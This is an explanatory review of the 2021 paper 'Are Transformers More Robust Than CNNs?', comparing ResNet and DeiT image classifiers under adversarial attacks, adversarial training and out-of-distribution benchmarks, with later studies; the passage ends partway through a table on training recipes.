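# "Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" by Bai, Mei, Yuille and Xie: the experiments and what later work made of them

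## The claim that transformers are more robust, and how the study tested it

Yutong Bai, Jieru Mei, Alan Yuille and Cihang Xie presented *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. The paper compared two kinds of image-recognition model, the convolutional neural network (CNN), long the standard in computer vision, and the vision transformer (ViT), introduced the year before. Two other groups had just reported that transformers handle altered or unfamiliar images better than CNNs. Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of similar size and accuracy. They found that the transformer had no advantage against deliberate attacks once they had adjusted the CNN. It kept a clear advantage on images unlike the training data, which they credited to its architecture and not to its training.

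### How the two models process an image

A CNN slides small filters, each a grid of learned numbers, across the picture. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs, and the next layer runs its own filters over these maps. A unit in an early layer therefore depends on only a few neighbouring pixels. Units in later layers cover larger areas, respond to more specific patterns and are less sensitive to the exact positions of those patterns, as Yuille and Liu (2018) describe in *Deep Nets*. The study's main CNN is ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters (learned numbers) and shortcuts that add each block's input to its output.

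*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) took the transformer from language processing and applied it directly to a sequence of image patches. The model cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap. An image of 384 by 384 pixels, for example, gives 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds information about the patch's position. The model also adds one extra vector, the class token, to the sequence and uses it to produce the final answer.

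The vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a small ordinary network. In self-attention the model computes three new vectors from each patch $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The patch's updated representation is a weighted mix of all the values,

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

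where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights depend on the image itself, and any patch can draw on any other from the first layer onward. A CNN's filters stay the same whatever the picture shows, and they reach only their near neighbours.

A CNN has useful built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn most of this from examples, and the first ViTs needed enormous training sets to do well. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the architecture but changed the training so that ImageNet alone, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was enough. They called their models DeiT. The small version, DeiT-S, has about 22 million parameters and is the main transformer in the study by Bai and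 colleagues.

### Training recipes and two kinds of robustness

A training recipe is everything about how a model learns except its architecture and data. It includes the optimizer, the rule for updating the model's parameters based on its errors. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum uses one step size for all parameters and smooths the direction over time, while AdamW scales the step separately for each parameter. A schedule lowers the step size during training, either in sudden drops or along a smooth cosine curve. The recipe also sets the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, and the data augmentation. RandAug distorts images at random, MixUp blends two images into one, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Augmentation is a form of regularization, which keeps a model from memorizing its training images.

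Any of these choices can change how a model behaves on difficult images, so two models with different recipes make a poor test of architecture. It also matters which difficult images the test uses. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that an attacker has changed on purpose to cause errors. In the usual version, the attacker may shift every pixel by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius, and looks for the shift $\delta$ that makes the model's loss $L$ as large as possible:

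$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The attacker normally knows the model and can use its gradients to alter the image. The altered image looks unchanged to a person.

Out-of-distribution robustness is accuracy on images that differ in kind from the training images, such as photographs with fog or digital noise, or objects in odd settings. Every model is tested on the same images, whereas in tests of adversarial robustness an attacker tailors each change to one model's weaknesses. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

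### The claims of early 2021

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) ran the broader of the two earlier comparisons, using ViTs with 86 million to 632 million parameters and ResNets with 23 million to 965 million. Each family included models pre-trained on ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images) and on JFT-300M, a private collection of about 300 million images. All the models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

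Bhojanapalli and colleagues' main conclusion was that, with enough pre-training data, ViTs are "at least as robust" as comparable ResNets. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs, the large ViT with 16-pixel patches scored 76.1% after pre-training on JFT-300M, while a somewhat bigger ResNet scored 69.2%. They describe ViTs trained only on ImageNet as weaker on corruptions than ResNets of comparable size, but the results in their appendix are more mixed. The same large ViT scored 49.3% against the ResNet's 53.4%, but the base-sized ViT scored 52.2%, ahead of the ResNets nearest to it in size on either side (50.2% and 51.1%).

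Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found no general advantage for transformers under deliberate attacks. They allowed changes of one brightness level per pixel and used PGD, an attack that follows the model's gradient in small steps. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the base ViT kept 14.3% accuracy and its ResNet counterpart 2.0%. After pre-training on JFT-300M, the ResNet did better, with 8.1% against the ViT's 5.4%. They concluded that the two families are "equally vulnerable" to PGD.

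Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) claimed in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers* that attacks using small perturbations succeed less often against ViTs than against CNNs.

Bai and colleagues argued that neither paper could support a general conclusion, because the models compared differed in size, training data, number of epochs and augmentation, and neither group had done much to find out what those differences contributed. Their example of the size difference was ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, compared with ViT-B, with about 86 million. In their introduction they make all these criticisms of both papers. In their review of related work they criticize only Shao and colleagues over training, which is more accurate.

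Most of this criticism fits the study by Shao and colleagues well. Their three pure ViTs had 49, 87 and 304 million parameters and were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Seven of their eight CNNs had 28 million parameters or fewer, and six of the eight were trained only on ImageNet. But the mismatch in data did not always favour the transformers, because one CNN was pre-trained on 100 million images and another on 940 million. They also tested T2T-ViT-14, a hybrid with 22 million parameters and no extra training data. Under the stronger of the study's two attacks, it was no more robust than a ResNet of similar size.

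The charge is weaker against Bhojanapalli and colleagues. They compared models from both families pre-trained on the same three datasets, and tested ResNets both smaller and larger than ViT-B. One pair was fairly closely matched. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the base ViT and a ResNet with more than twice its parameters both reached about 84% accuracy on ordinary images, but on corrupted images the ViT reached 65.8% and the ResNet 59.9%. The charge still applies to the training recipe, because they used finished models from two research projects and did not vary the optimizer, schedule or augmentation. They therefore could not separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

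### The matched pair

Bai and colleagues mainly compared DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are close in size, and trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. They trained ResNet-50 with the standard CNN recipe, which used SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 that fell tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularization except weight decay, which mildly pulls the parameters toward zero. They trained DeiT-S with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0005 on a cosine schedule, weight decay, RandAug, MixUp and CutMix.

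Bai and colleagues shortened the usual DeiT-S training recipe, which runs for 300 epochs, and removed random erasing (blanking out part of an image), stochastic depth (skipping layers at random during training) and repeated augmentation (using several altered copies of one image in a batch). They judged that this much regularization would be too heavy for a short run. Clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary test images) was 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

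They call this a unified training set-up, which slightly overstates the match. Size, data, epochs and clean accuracy are equalized, but the optimizer, the schedule and above all the augmentation still differ. DeiT-S was trained on distorted, blended and patched-together images, and ResNet-50 was not. Bai and colleagues kept this augmentation because DeiT-S overfits and loses a good deal of accuracy without it. Still, any gap in robustness between the two models could come from the training recipe, and most of the study's further experiments test whether it does.

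### What counts as a fair comparison

A fair comparison can mean that both models get the same training recipe, that each gets the recipe that suits it best, or that both reach equal clean accuracy. These definitions conflict in practice, and Bai and colleagues use all three in their tests on out-of-distribution images.

| CNN | Its recipe | Transformer | Clean accuracy, CNN / transformer | What is equal |
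|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard CNN recipe, 100 epochs | DeiT-S | 76.9% / 76.8% | Clean accuracy |
| ResNet-50* | The shortened DeiT recipe, 100 epochs | DeiT-S | 76.3% / 76.8% | Recipe |
| ResNet-50-Best | SGD, cosine schedule, RandAug and MixUp, 100 epochs | DeiT-S | 75.7% / 76.8% | Neither; the CNN gets its best recipe |
| ResNet-50 | Default DeiT recipe, 300 epochs | DeiT-S | 78.1% / 79.9% | Recipe |
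| ResNet-101 | Default DeiT recipe, 300 epochs | DeiT-S | 80.2% / 79.9% | Recipe and clean accuracy, but not size |
| ResNet-200 | Default DeiT recipe, 300 epochs | DeiT-B | 82.1% / 81.8% | Recipe and clean accuracy, but not size |

Bai and colleagues chose the best recipe for the CNN by its scores on unfamiliar images, using the same benchmarks on which they then compared the models. They did no such search for DeiT-S. This favors the CNN, so if the transformer still leads, that is stronger evidence that it is more robust.

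Bai and colleagues tested robustness to attacks differently. They gave ResNet-50 the transformer ingredients that helped it and left out those that made its training unstable, which is closest to the best-recipe meaning. Against pixel-level attacks, the ingredient that helped was the activation function, the simple non-linear step between layers. Most people would count that as part of the network, so Bai and colleagues are stretching the term "training recipes" when they write that CNNs become as robust as transformers by adopting theirs.

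Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected to matching the models' training recipes. They argued that this can weaken one of the models, and that cutting DeiT to 100 epochs with fewer regularizers makes it "underperform significantly". Someone choosing a model for real use learns little from comparing weakened versions. They also distrusted parameter counts as a measure of capacity, because two large ViTs that differ mainly in patch size both have about 305 million parameters, yet one needs roughly four times as much computation per image. In their own comparison, they kept each model's standard recipe.

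The results in Bai and colleagues' paper support the complaint that the short training schedule held DeiT back more than ResNet-50. With the full 300-epoch recipe, DeiT-S rises from 76.8% to 79.9%, a gain of 3.1 points, while ResNet-50 gains only 1.8 from the same change. Bai and colleagues had foreseen this problem and included the 300-epoch runs in the table to address it. They considered a direct comparison with ResNet-50 unfair too, because DeiT-S was now also more accurate on clean images, so they used larger ResNets to match its accuracy. The transformers still did better on unfamiliar images.

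That addresses the worry that a short run distorted the out-of-distribution result. It does less to address the concern that the CNN was at a disadvantage because it had to use a recipe designed for transformers. In one of the study's own 100-epoch tests, switching ResNet-50 from SGD to AdamW lowered its clean accuracy by a full point. Bai and colleagues also did not repeat the experiments on attacks at 300 epochs. Some of the disagreement is about purpose. Pinto and colleagues wanted to know which model to pick, while Bai and colleagues wanted to know what causes the difference, which requires holding things constant even if the models perform worse.

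### Yuille's earlier work

The study draws on two earlier papers that Yuille and Xie wrote with others. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that the usual CNN activation function weakens training against attacks, and used the same 100-epoch schedule for ResNet-50. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack with textured patches that the study uses alongside pixel-level ones. In their essay, written before vision transformers existed, Yuille and Liu argue that networks which do well on benchmark datasets can fail badly on other images, because no dataset is large enough to represent the real world. They cite a sofa detector whose average precision ran from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera's viewpoint. They also calculate that a graphics program that draws a single object from 13 settings, with 1,000 values for each, can produce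 $10^{39}$ different images. They trace adversarial examples partly to the same cause, since a finite training set leaves infinitely many nearby images on which a network may go wrong. Average accuracy on a random sample hides such failures, so they want testers to pay attention to the worst cases, and they propose extending adversarial attacks from pixel changes to larger ones, such as covering part of an object.

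## Attacks designed to fool the classifier

Yuille and Liu had asked for tests that measure worst-case performance instead of the average. Bai and colleagues ran two such tests, one in which the attacker may change every pixel slightly and another in which the attacker covers a small part of the picture with textured patches.

### How the pixel attacks work

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a perturbation radius $\epsilon$ of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by up to 4. A radius of 0.001 allows a change of only about a quarter of 1, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would round the change away.

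PGD, short for projected gradient descent, builds the altered image in steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the model's loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. At each step, it moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, then clips any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. PGD-5 takes five steps and PGD-100 takes a hundred, which usually makes the attack stronger.

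AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to tune. Two are versions of PGD that maximize different losses. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, works by trial and error without gradients, which helps expose models that seem robust only because their gradients are unhelpful to an attacker. A model counts as robust on an image only if it withstands all four attacks.

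Bai and colleagues first attacked their normally trained models with AutoAttack on the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. At a radius of 0.001, the transformer, DeiT-S, kept 22.1% accuracy and the CNN, ResNet-50, kept 17.8%. At 4/255, the usual radius in ImageNet research, both models fell to 0%.

### Adversarial training

To get a meaningful comparison at 4/255, Bai and colleagues had to train the models to resist attacks. Adversarial training solves

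$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging shift $\delta$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data $D$, and the outer minimum picks the parameters $\theta$ that make this worst-case loss small on average. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the images using the current model, then updates the model on the attacked images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training uses a few PGD steps to approximate it. Bai and colleagues used a single step to save computing time.

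This worked on ResNet-50 but not on DeiT-S, which had about 4% accuracy against PGD-5. Bai and colleagues argued that combining attacks with RandAug, MixUp and CutMix made the training images too hard to learn from. They therefore strengthened the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAug's distortion setting from 1 to 9. DeiT-S then reached about 44%.

Bai et al. also trained DeiT-S with the CNN recipe, which uses SGD, a stepped learning-rate schedule and no strong augmentation. Training was stable, but clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%, and accuracy against PGD-100 fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. They blamed overfitting and the large differences in size among the attention layers' gradients, which AdamW can correct for but SGD cannot.

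Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, the optimizer used for the transformer. With the transformer's three strong augmentations, training became unstable and sometimes collapsed. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with GELU, which DeiT-S already uses, helped.

| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
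| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

That one change closed a gap of about 8 points under PGD-100 and 9 under AutoAttack, and slightly raised clean accuracy. Training for robustness still lowered all three models' clean accuracy by roughly ten points compared with normal training.

The explanation comes from *Smooth Adversarial Training*, an earlier paper by Xie, Tan and colleagues. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU multiplies its input $u$ by $\Phi(u)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$, and its slope changes gradually. Adversarial training uses gradients both to find the attack and to update the model, and these gradients depend on the slope of every activation they pass through. When a small change to the image pushes many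 ReLU inputs across zero, the gradient changes abruptly, so the gradient at the starting image poorly predicts how the loss will change a little further away. This makes the training attacks weaker and the updates less useful, which should matter a good deal when the attack takes only one step.

The result is solid evidence that a CNN can match DeiT-S against this attack without self-attention. It doesn't show that the transformer's training recipe helps a CNN, since the optimizer and the augmentation both failed on ResNet-50. DeiT-S was trained with AdamW and strong augmentation, while the ResNet-50 that matched it was trained with SGD and without strong augmentation. Bai and colleagues also report no run of DeiT-S with ReLU, which would have shown whether the transformer depends on a smooth activation as much as the CNN does.

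### Textured patches

The Texture Patch Attack, from the *PatchAttack* paper, pastes patches from a prepared dictionary of textures onto the image and optimizes their pattern. Bai and colleagues allowed four patches covering at most 10% of the image and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack. They used normally trained models because these already had some resistance. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%.

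Bai and colleagues suspected that data augmentation affected the results, because training with CutMix already includes images with a rectangle pasted in from another image. To test this, they trained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three augmentations.

| Model and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
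| ResNet-50, MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, RandAug and MixUp | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAug and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50, MixUp and CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

CutMix alone removes the gap. MixUp helps a little on its own but hurts when added to CutMix. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where both models have the same augmentation and score within a point of each other. Bai and colleagues put more weight on ResNet-50's 52.4%, and on a harder test with ten patches, where the same version of ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S by 34.5% to 28.9%. But they found that version by trying eight combinations on the CNN, and they didn't try other combinations on the transformer, which might also do better without MixUp.

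The ResNet-50 models in the table may also differ in their learning-rate schedule. The four trained with two or three augmentations have exactly the same clean accuracies as four models trained elsewhere in the paper with a cosine schedule, while the one trained without augmentation matches the model trained with a stepped schedule. If the schedule did change, it probably explains little of the 29-point improvement.

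A stronger patch attack produced a different result. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S. Their attack replaced one 16-by-16-pixel square, about 0.5% of the image, with pixels of any colour, and used the model's gradients to refine the colours over up to 10,000 steps. Among images that both models had classified correctly, one patch fooled DeiT-S 61.5% of the time and ResNet-50 30.6% of the time. Four patches raised the rates to 100% and 87.2%.

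Gu and colleagues traced the difference to self-attention. An optimized patch can draw the model's attention to itself and away from the object, and in a transformer this affects the whole image at once. When they corrupted patches with ordinary noise or blur instead, DeiT-S was the more robust model, apparently because it attended less to the damaged areas. The attacks had an advantage against DeiT-S because Gu and colleagues lined up their patches with the squares into which it cuts the image, so each patch completely controlled one of the model's inputs. Still, their result fits the claim that transformers have no advantage against patch attacks, but is evidence against the stronger claim that transformers and CNNs are equally robust.

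### Very small changes to normally trained models

In the published version of their study, retitled *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao and colleagues still held that transformers are more robust. Like Pinto and colleagues, they used models that had already been trained, each with its own recipe, instead of matching the training. They attacked each model using 1,000 images.

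Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, the small ViT kept 48.1% accuracy and a DeiT-S trained with a CNN teacher kept 43.1%. No CNN exceeded 21.6%, and a ResNet-50 variant scored 13.2%. But some transformers did no better than the CNNs. Swin-S, which limits self-attention to small windows of the image, scored 7.9%, and the hybrid T2T-ViT-14 scored 12.9%. The weaker 40-step PGD attack had made Swin-S look fairly robust, with 40.0% against 28.2% for the ResNet-50 variant. MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches but uses neither convolution nor self-attention, scored 34.5% under AutoAttack, so self-attention cannot be the only thing that helps.

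Shao and colleagues think the explanation is that CNNs rely more on fine patterns that a small attack can easily disturb, and that transformers with added convolutional layers pick up the same weakness. They split each PGD perturbation into a coarse part and a fine part, such as thin lines and pixel-level noise, and applied one part at a time. At a radius of 0.01, the fine part alone left the base-sized ViT with 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet-50 variant with 3.3%. The coarse part alone left them with 55.8% and 59.0%. Because the researchers filtered the perturbations after PGD had produced them, they did not measure how well each model would resist an attack designed to be coarse from the start.

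Shao and colleagues also tested the models with randomized smoothing, which does not depend on finding a good attack. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and calculates a radius within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change that answer. They added a trained noise remover to each model. At a radius of 0.5, DeiT-S had a certified accuracy of 44.8%, compared with 26.8% for ResNet-50 and 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S, a 2022 CNN that uses many of the transformer's design choices but not self-attention.

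Both findings can be right because they apply to different models and attack strengths. Shao and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to resist attacks, using changes far below one brightness level. Bai and colleagues' own figures, 22.1% against 17.8%, show a difference in the same direction. Bai and colleagues' finding of equal robustness applies to adversarially trained models at 4/255, where every normally trained model in either study would fail. Shao and colleagues' adversarial training experiments do not contradict that finding, because they used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images.

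On the size of the gap, however, the study by Shao and colleagues supports Bai and colleagues' warning about training. Training alone accounts for a 20-point difference between two base-sized ViTs with the same architecture. The one pre-trained on ImageNet-21k kept 39.8%, while the other kept 59.8% after training on ImageNet alone with a method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when they shift slightly.

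### Newer networks and attacks not seen in training

In a more thorough comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) partly confirmed the GELU result but found that Bai and colleagues' two adversarially trained models were nearly equal only against the type of attack they had trained on. On 5,000 images, ResNet-50 scored 35.5% against AutoAttack at 4/255 and the transformer scored 36.6%. Singh and colleagues then tested the models under two other limits on the attacker, which neither model had trained against. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, and an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of their absolute sizes, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot. The transformer scored 41.4% under the $\ell_2$ attack and 21.8% under the $\ell_1$ attack, while ResNet-50 scored 18.2% and 3.9%.

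Singh and colleagues then compared ConvNeXt-T, a small ConvNeXt, with ViT-S, which has the same architecture as DeiT-S. They trained both against attacks at 4/255 and improved the training one step at a time. They also tried replacing the first layer, a patch stem that cuts the image into separate blocks, with a convolutional stem, a few layers of overlapping filters that shrink the image gradually. The columns for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ give the scores after the last step.

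| Model | Basic training | Pre-trained start | Plus heavy augmentation | 300 epochs instead of 50 | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

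Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from pre-trained models, which already classified ordinary ImageNet photographs well. When they started from random weights instead, a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed to train, a problem that Bai and colleagues had handled by introducing augmentation gradually. Pre-training let Singh and colleagues use heavy augmentation at full strength from the first epoch, which improved the ConvNeXt by about five points. ViT-S gained almost nothing from the augmentation until they also trained it for longer.

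With basic training and patch stems, the CNN led the Transformer by 5.3 points. With all the changes applied, it led by 1.4 points (49.5% to 48.1%) and had somewhat more parameters (28.6 million against 22.8 million). Better training added 11 to 14 points to each model, so training mattered far more than the choice between convolution and self-attention.

The order reversed on the unfamiliar attacks, where ViT-S led by about two points. Among models of about 88 million parameters, ConvNeXt-B likewise led by 56.1% to 54.7% on the familiar attack but trailed by 49.1% to 56.3% on $\ell_2$. The convolutional stem gave both small models large gains on unfamiliar attacks, and Singh and colleagues could not explain why. ResNet-50 already begins with a convolution, so the lack of a convolutional stem cannot explain its poor results on those attacks. Convolution itself cannot explain them either,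 because ConvNeXt-T is also convolutional and does much better.

### The strongest models on ImageNet

Larger models have since passed these scores. Researchers usually compare them on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack and ranks it by its best known robust accuracy, which also accounts for attacks adapted to that model. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), RobustBench lists 30 ImageNet models at a radius of 4/255, and none of its tables includes a model from after 2024. The highest AutoAttack score among the 30 is 62.12%, from Swin-L, a large Swin transformer, combined with MeanSparse, which modifies a trained model to remove small variations in its internal features. The combined model's clean accuracy is 78.80%.

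That score may be too high. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse seemed to raise the leading model's score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered it to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified model. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories. The leaderboard's founders invite such adapted attacks because, as they explain in *RobustBench*, researchers can end up designing defenses that work specifically against AutoAttack.

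*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison of architectures. It lists AutoAttack results at 4/255 on 1,000 images for four models without MeanSparse: 62.3% for Swin-L, 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.7% for ViT-B and 42.2% for ResNet-101. ViT-B and ResNet-101 are much smaller than the other two, and ResNet-101 had a shorter, older training recipe. But Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L both have about 197 million parameters and trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation, and their results differ by only 22 images. Both designs had done badly in Shao and colleagues' tests, where Swin-S scored 7.9% and ConvNeXt-S 15.9%, so the robustness of a normally trained model is a poor guide to how robust its architecture can become with adversarial training.

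Reznik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such models classify images as people do. They generated images on which two robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each model predicted individual choices at about chance level, while the majority view of other participants predicted them about 86% of the time.

The highest score comes from ViT-g/14, a very large plain vision transformer outside Bunzel's list. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), including Cihang Xie, trained it on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images. Its accuracy was 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 83.9% on clean images. It processed about 12 billion images at low resolution during training before moving to larger ones, whereas 29 of the 30 models on the leaderboard used no data beyond ImageNet. Its lead of almost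 nine points is therefore weak evidence about whether a CNN of the same size, trained on the same data, would do as well.

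## Images unlike the training data

ResNet-50 became as robust as DeiT-S to adversarial attacks once Bai and colleagues changed its activation function or its data augmentation. On out-of-distribution images, it remained less robust than DeiT-S under every training change they tried. This gap is smaller than their wording suggests, and none of their experiments isolates self-attention, which they proposed as the cause.

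### The three test sets

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unedited photographs from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, chosen because image models misclassify them. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded candidates from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran two ResNet-50 models on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a photograph if the models classified any crop correctly, or if either model gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear images from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 80 entered the test set. Many errors involve backgrounds, since the models had learned, for example, to associate snow with shovels. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of the images correctly.

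ImageNet-C contains artificially damaged copies of ordinary ImageNet test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Their summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE):

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

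Here $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older CNN, keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

Stylized-ImageNet replaces the local texture of each image but keeps the overall shapes, so a model has to recognize objects by their shape. Bhojanapalli and colleagues cite work by Robert Geirhos and others, who found that CNNs trained on ImageNet, unlike people, tend to rely more on texture than on shape. All three test sets are still in use, and *EasyRobust* (2025), a software library for robustness research, includes them.

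DeiT-S did better on images unlike the training data than a ResNet-50 trained with the standard CNN recipe, although the two models were almost equally accurate on ordinary images. DeiT-S scored 12.2% on ImageNet-A and 13.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 3.2% and 8.3% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, DeiT-S scored 48.0 and ResNet-50 scored 57.9.

Bai and colleagues label their ImageNet-C scores mCE, but the scores are almost certainly plain average error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with 23.9% error on clean images. The ResNet-50 in the study had 23.1% error on clean images, so its score of 57.9 is far too low to be the same measure. Bai and colleagues also call the score an "error rate" in the notes to their code. Hendrycks and Dietterich do allow other baselines for mCE, including one that is always wrong, which would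 make it a plain average. Other papers, such as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), distinguish the two measures.

This makes comparisons with other papers misleading, though it does not affect comparisons within the study. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) reports an mCE of 45.45 for ViT-L/16, a transformer with about 14 times as many parameters as DeiT-S and much more training data. That figure is on a different scale from the 42.8 that DeiT-S reached after longer training, so the lower number does not show that DeiT-S did better.

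### Why ImageNet-A counts against ResNets

ImageNet-A contains only images that two ResNet-50s misclassified, so the test is biased against ResNet-50. Suppose two models each classify half of a set of photographs correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If someone removes every photograph that the first model got right, the first model scores 0% on the rest and the second still scores 50%, though neither model is better. Bhojanapalli and colleagues warned in their own study that the images "might be harder for ResNets by design".

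Real models share many of their errors, so the bias is smaller than in this example. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DenseNet-121, a CNN that was not used to select the images, scored only about 2%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers also do badly on these images. The direction of the bias is clear, but none of these studies measured how much of DeiT-S's nine-point lead it explains.

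A model's lead on ImageNet-A can also depend on how the tester prepares the images. Paul and Chen reported that ViT-L/16 scored 28.1%, 4.3 times the score of a large BiT model, and cited this as evidence that transformers are more robust. BiT models are scaled-up ResNets pre-trained on large datasets. In a supplement, Pinto and colleagues tested the same two designs using the resizing and cropping that a widely used model library recommends for each. BiT then scored 53.1% and ViT-L/16 46.4%. The smallest BiT rose from 11.0% to 26.9%, ahead of the base-sized ViT at 23.3%. Pinto and colleagues consider comparisons between ResNets and other architectures on ImageNet-A unfair, and suggest that the new preparation weakened the effect of how the images were selected.

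### What the training recipe contributes

Bai and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 with the whole shortened DeiT recipe and called the result ResNet-50\*. It closed 14% of the gap on ImageNet-A, 23% on ImageNet-C and none on Stylized-ImageNet. They suspected that this recipe was limiting the CNN, so they changed the schedule, the optimizer and the augmentation one after another and kept whatever helped.

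| Model | Optimizer and schedule | Augmentation | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD, stepped | None | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | None | 77.4% | 3.3% | 56.9 | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW, cosine | None | 76.4% | 3.1% | 59.3 | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | RandAug, CutMix | 76.7% | 6.3% | 56.3 | 7.1% |
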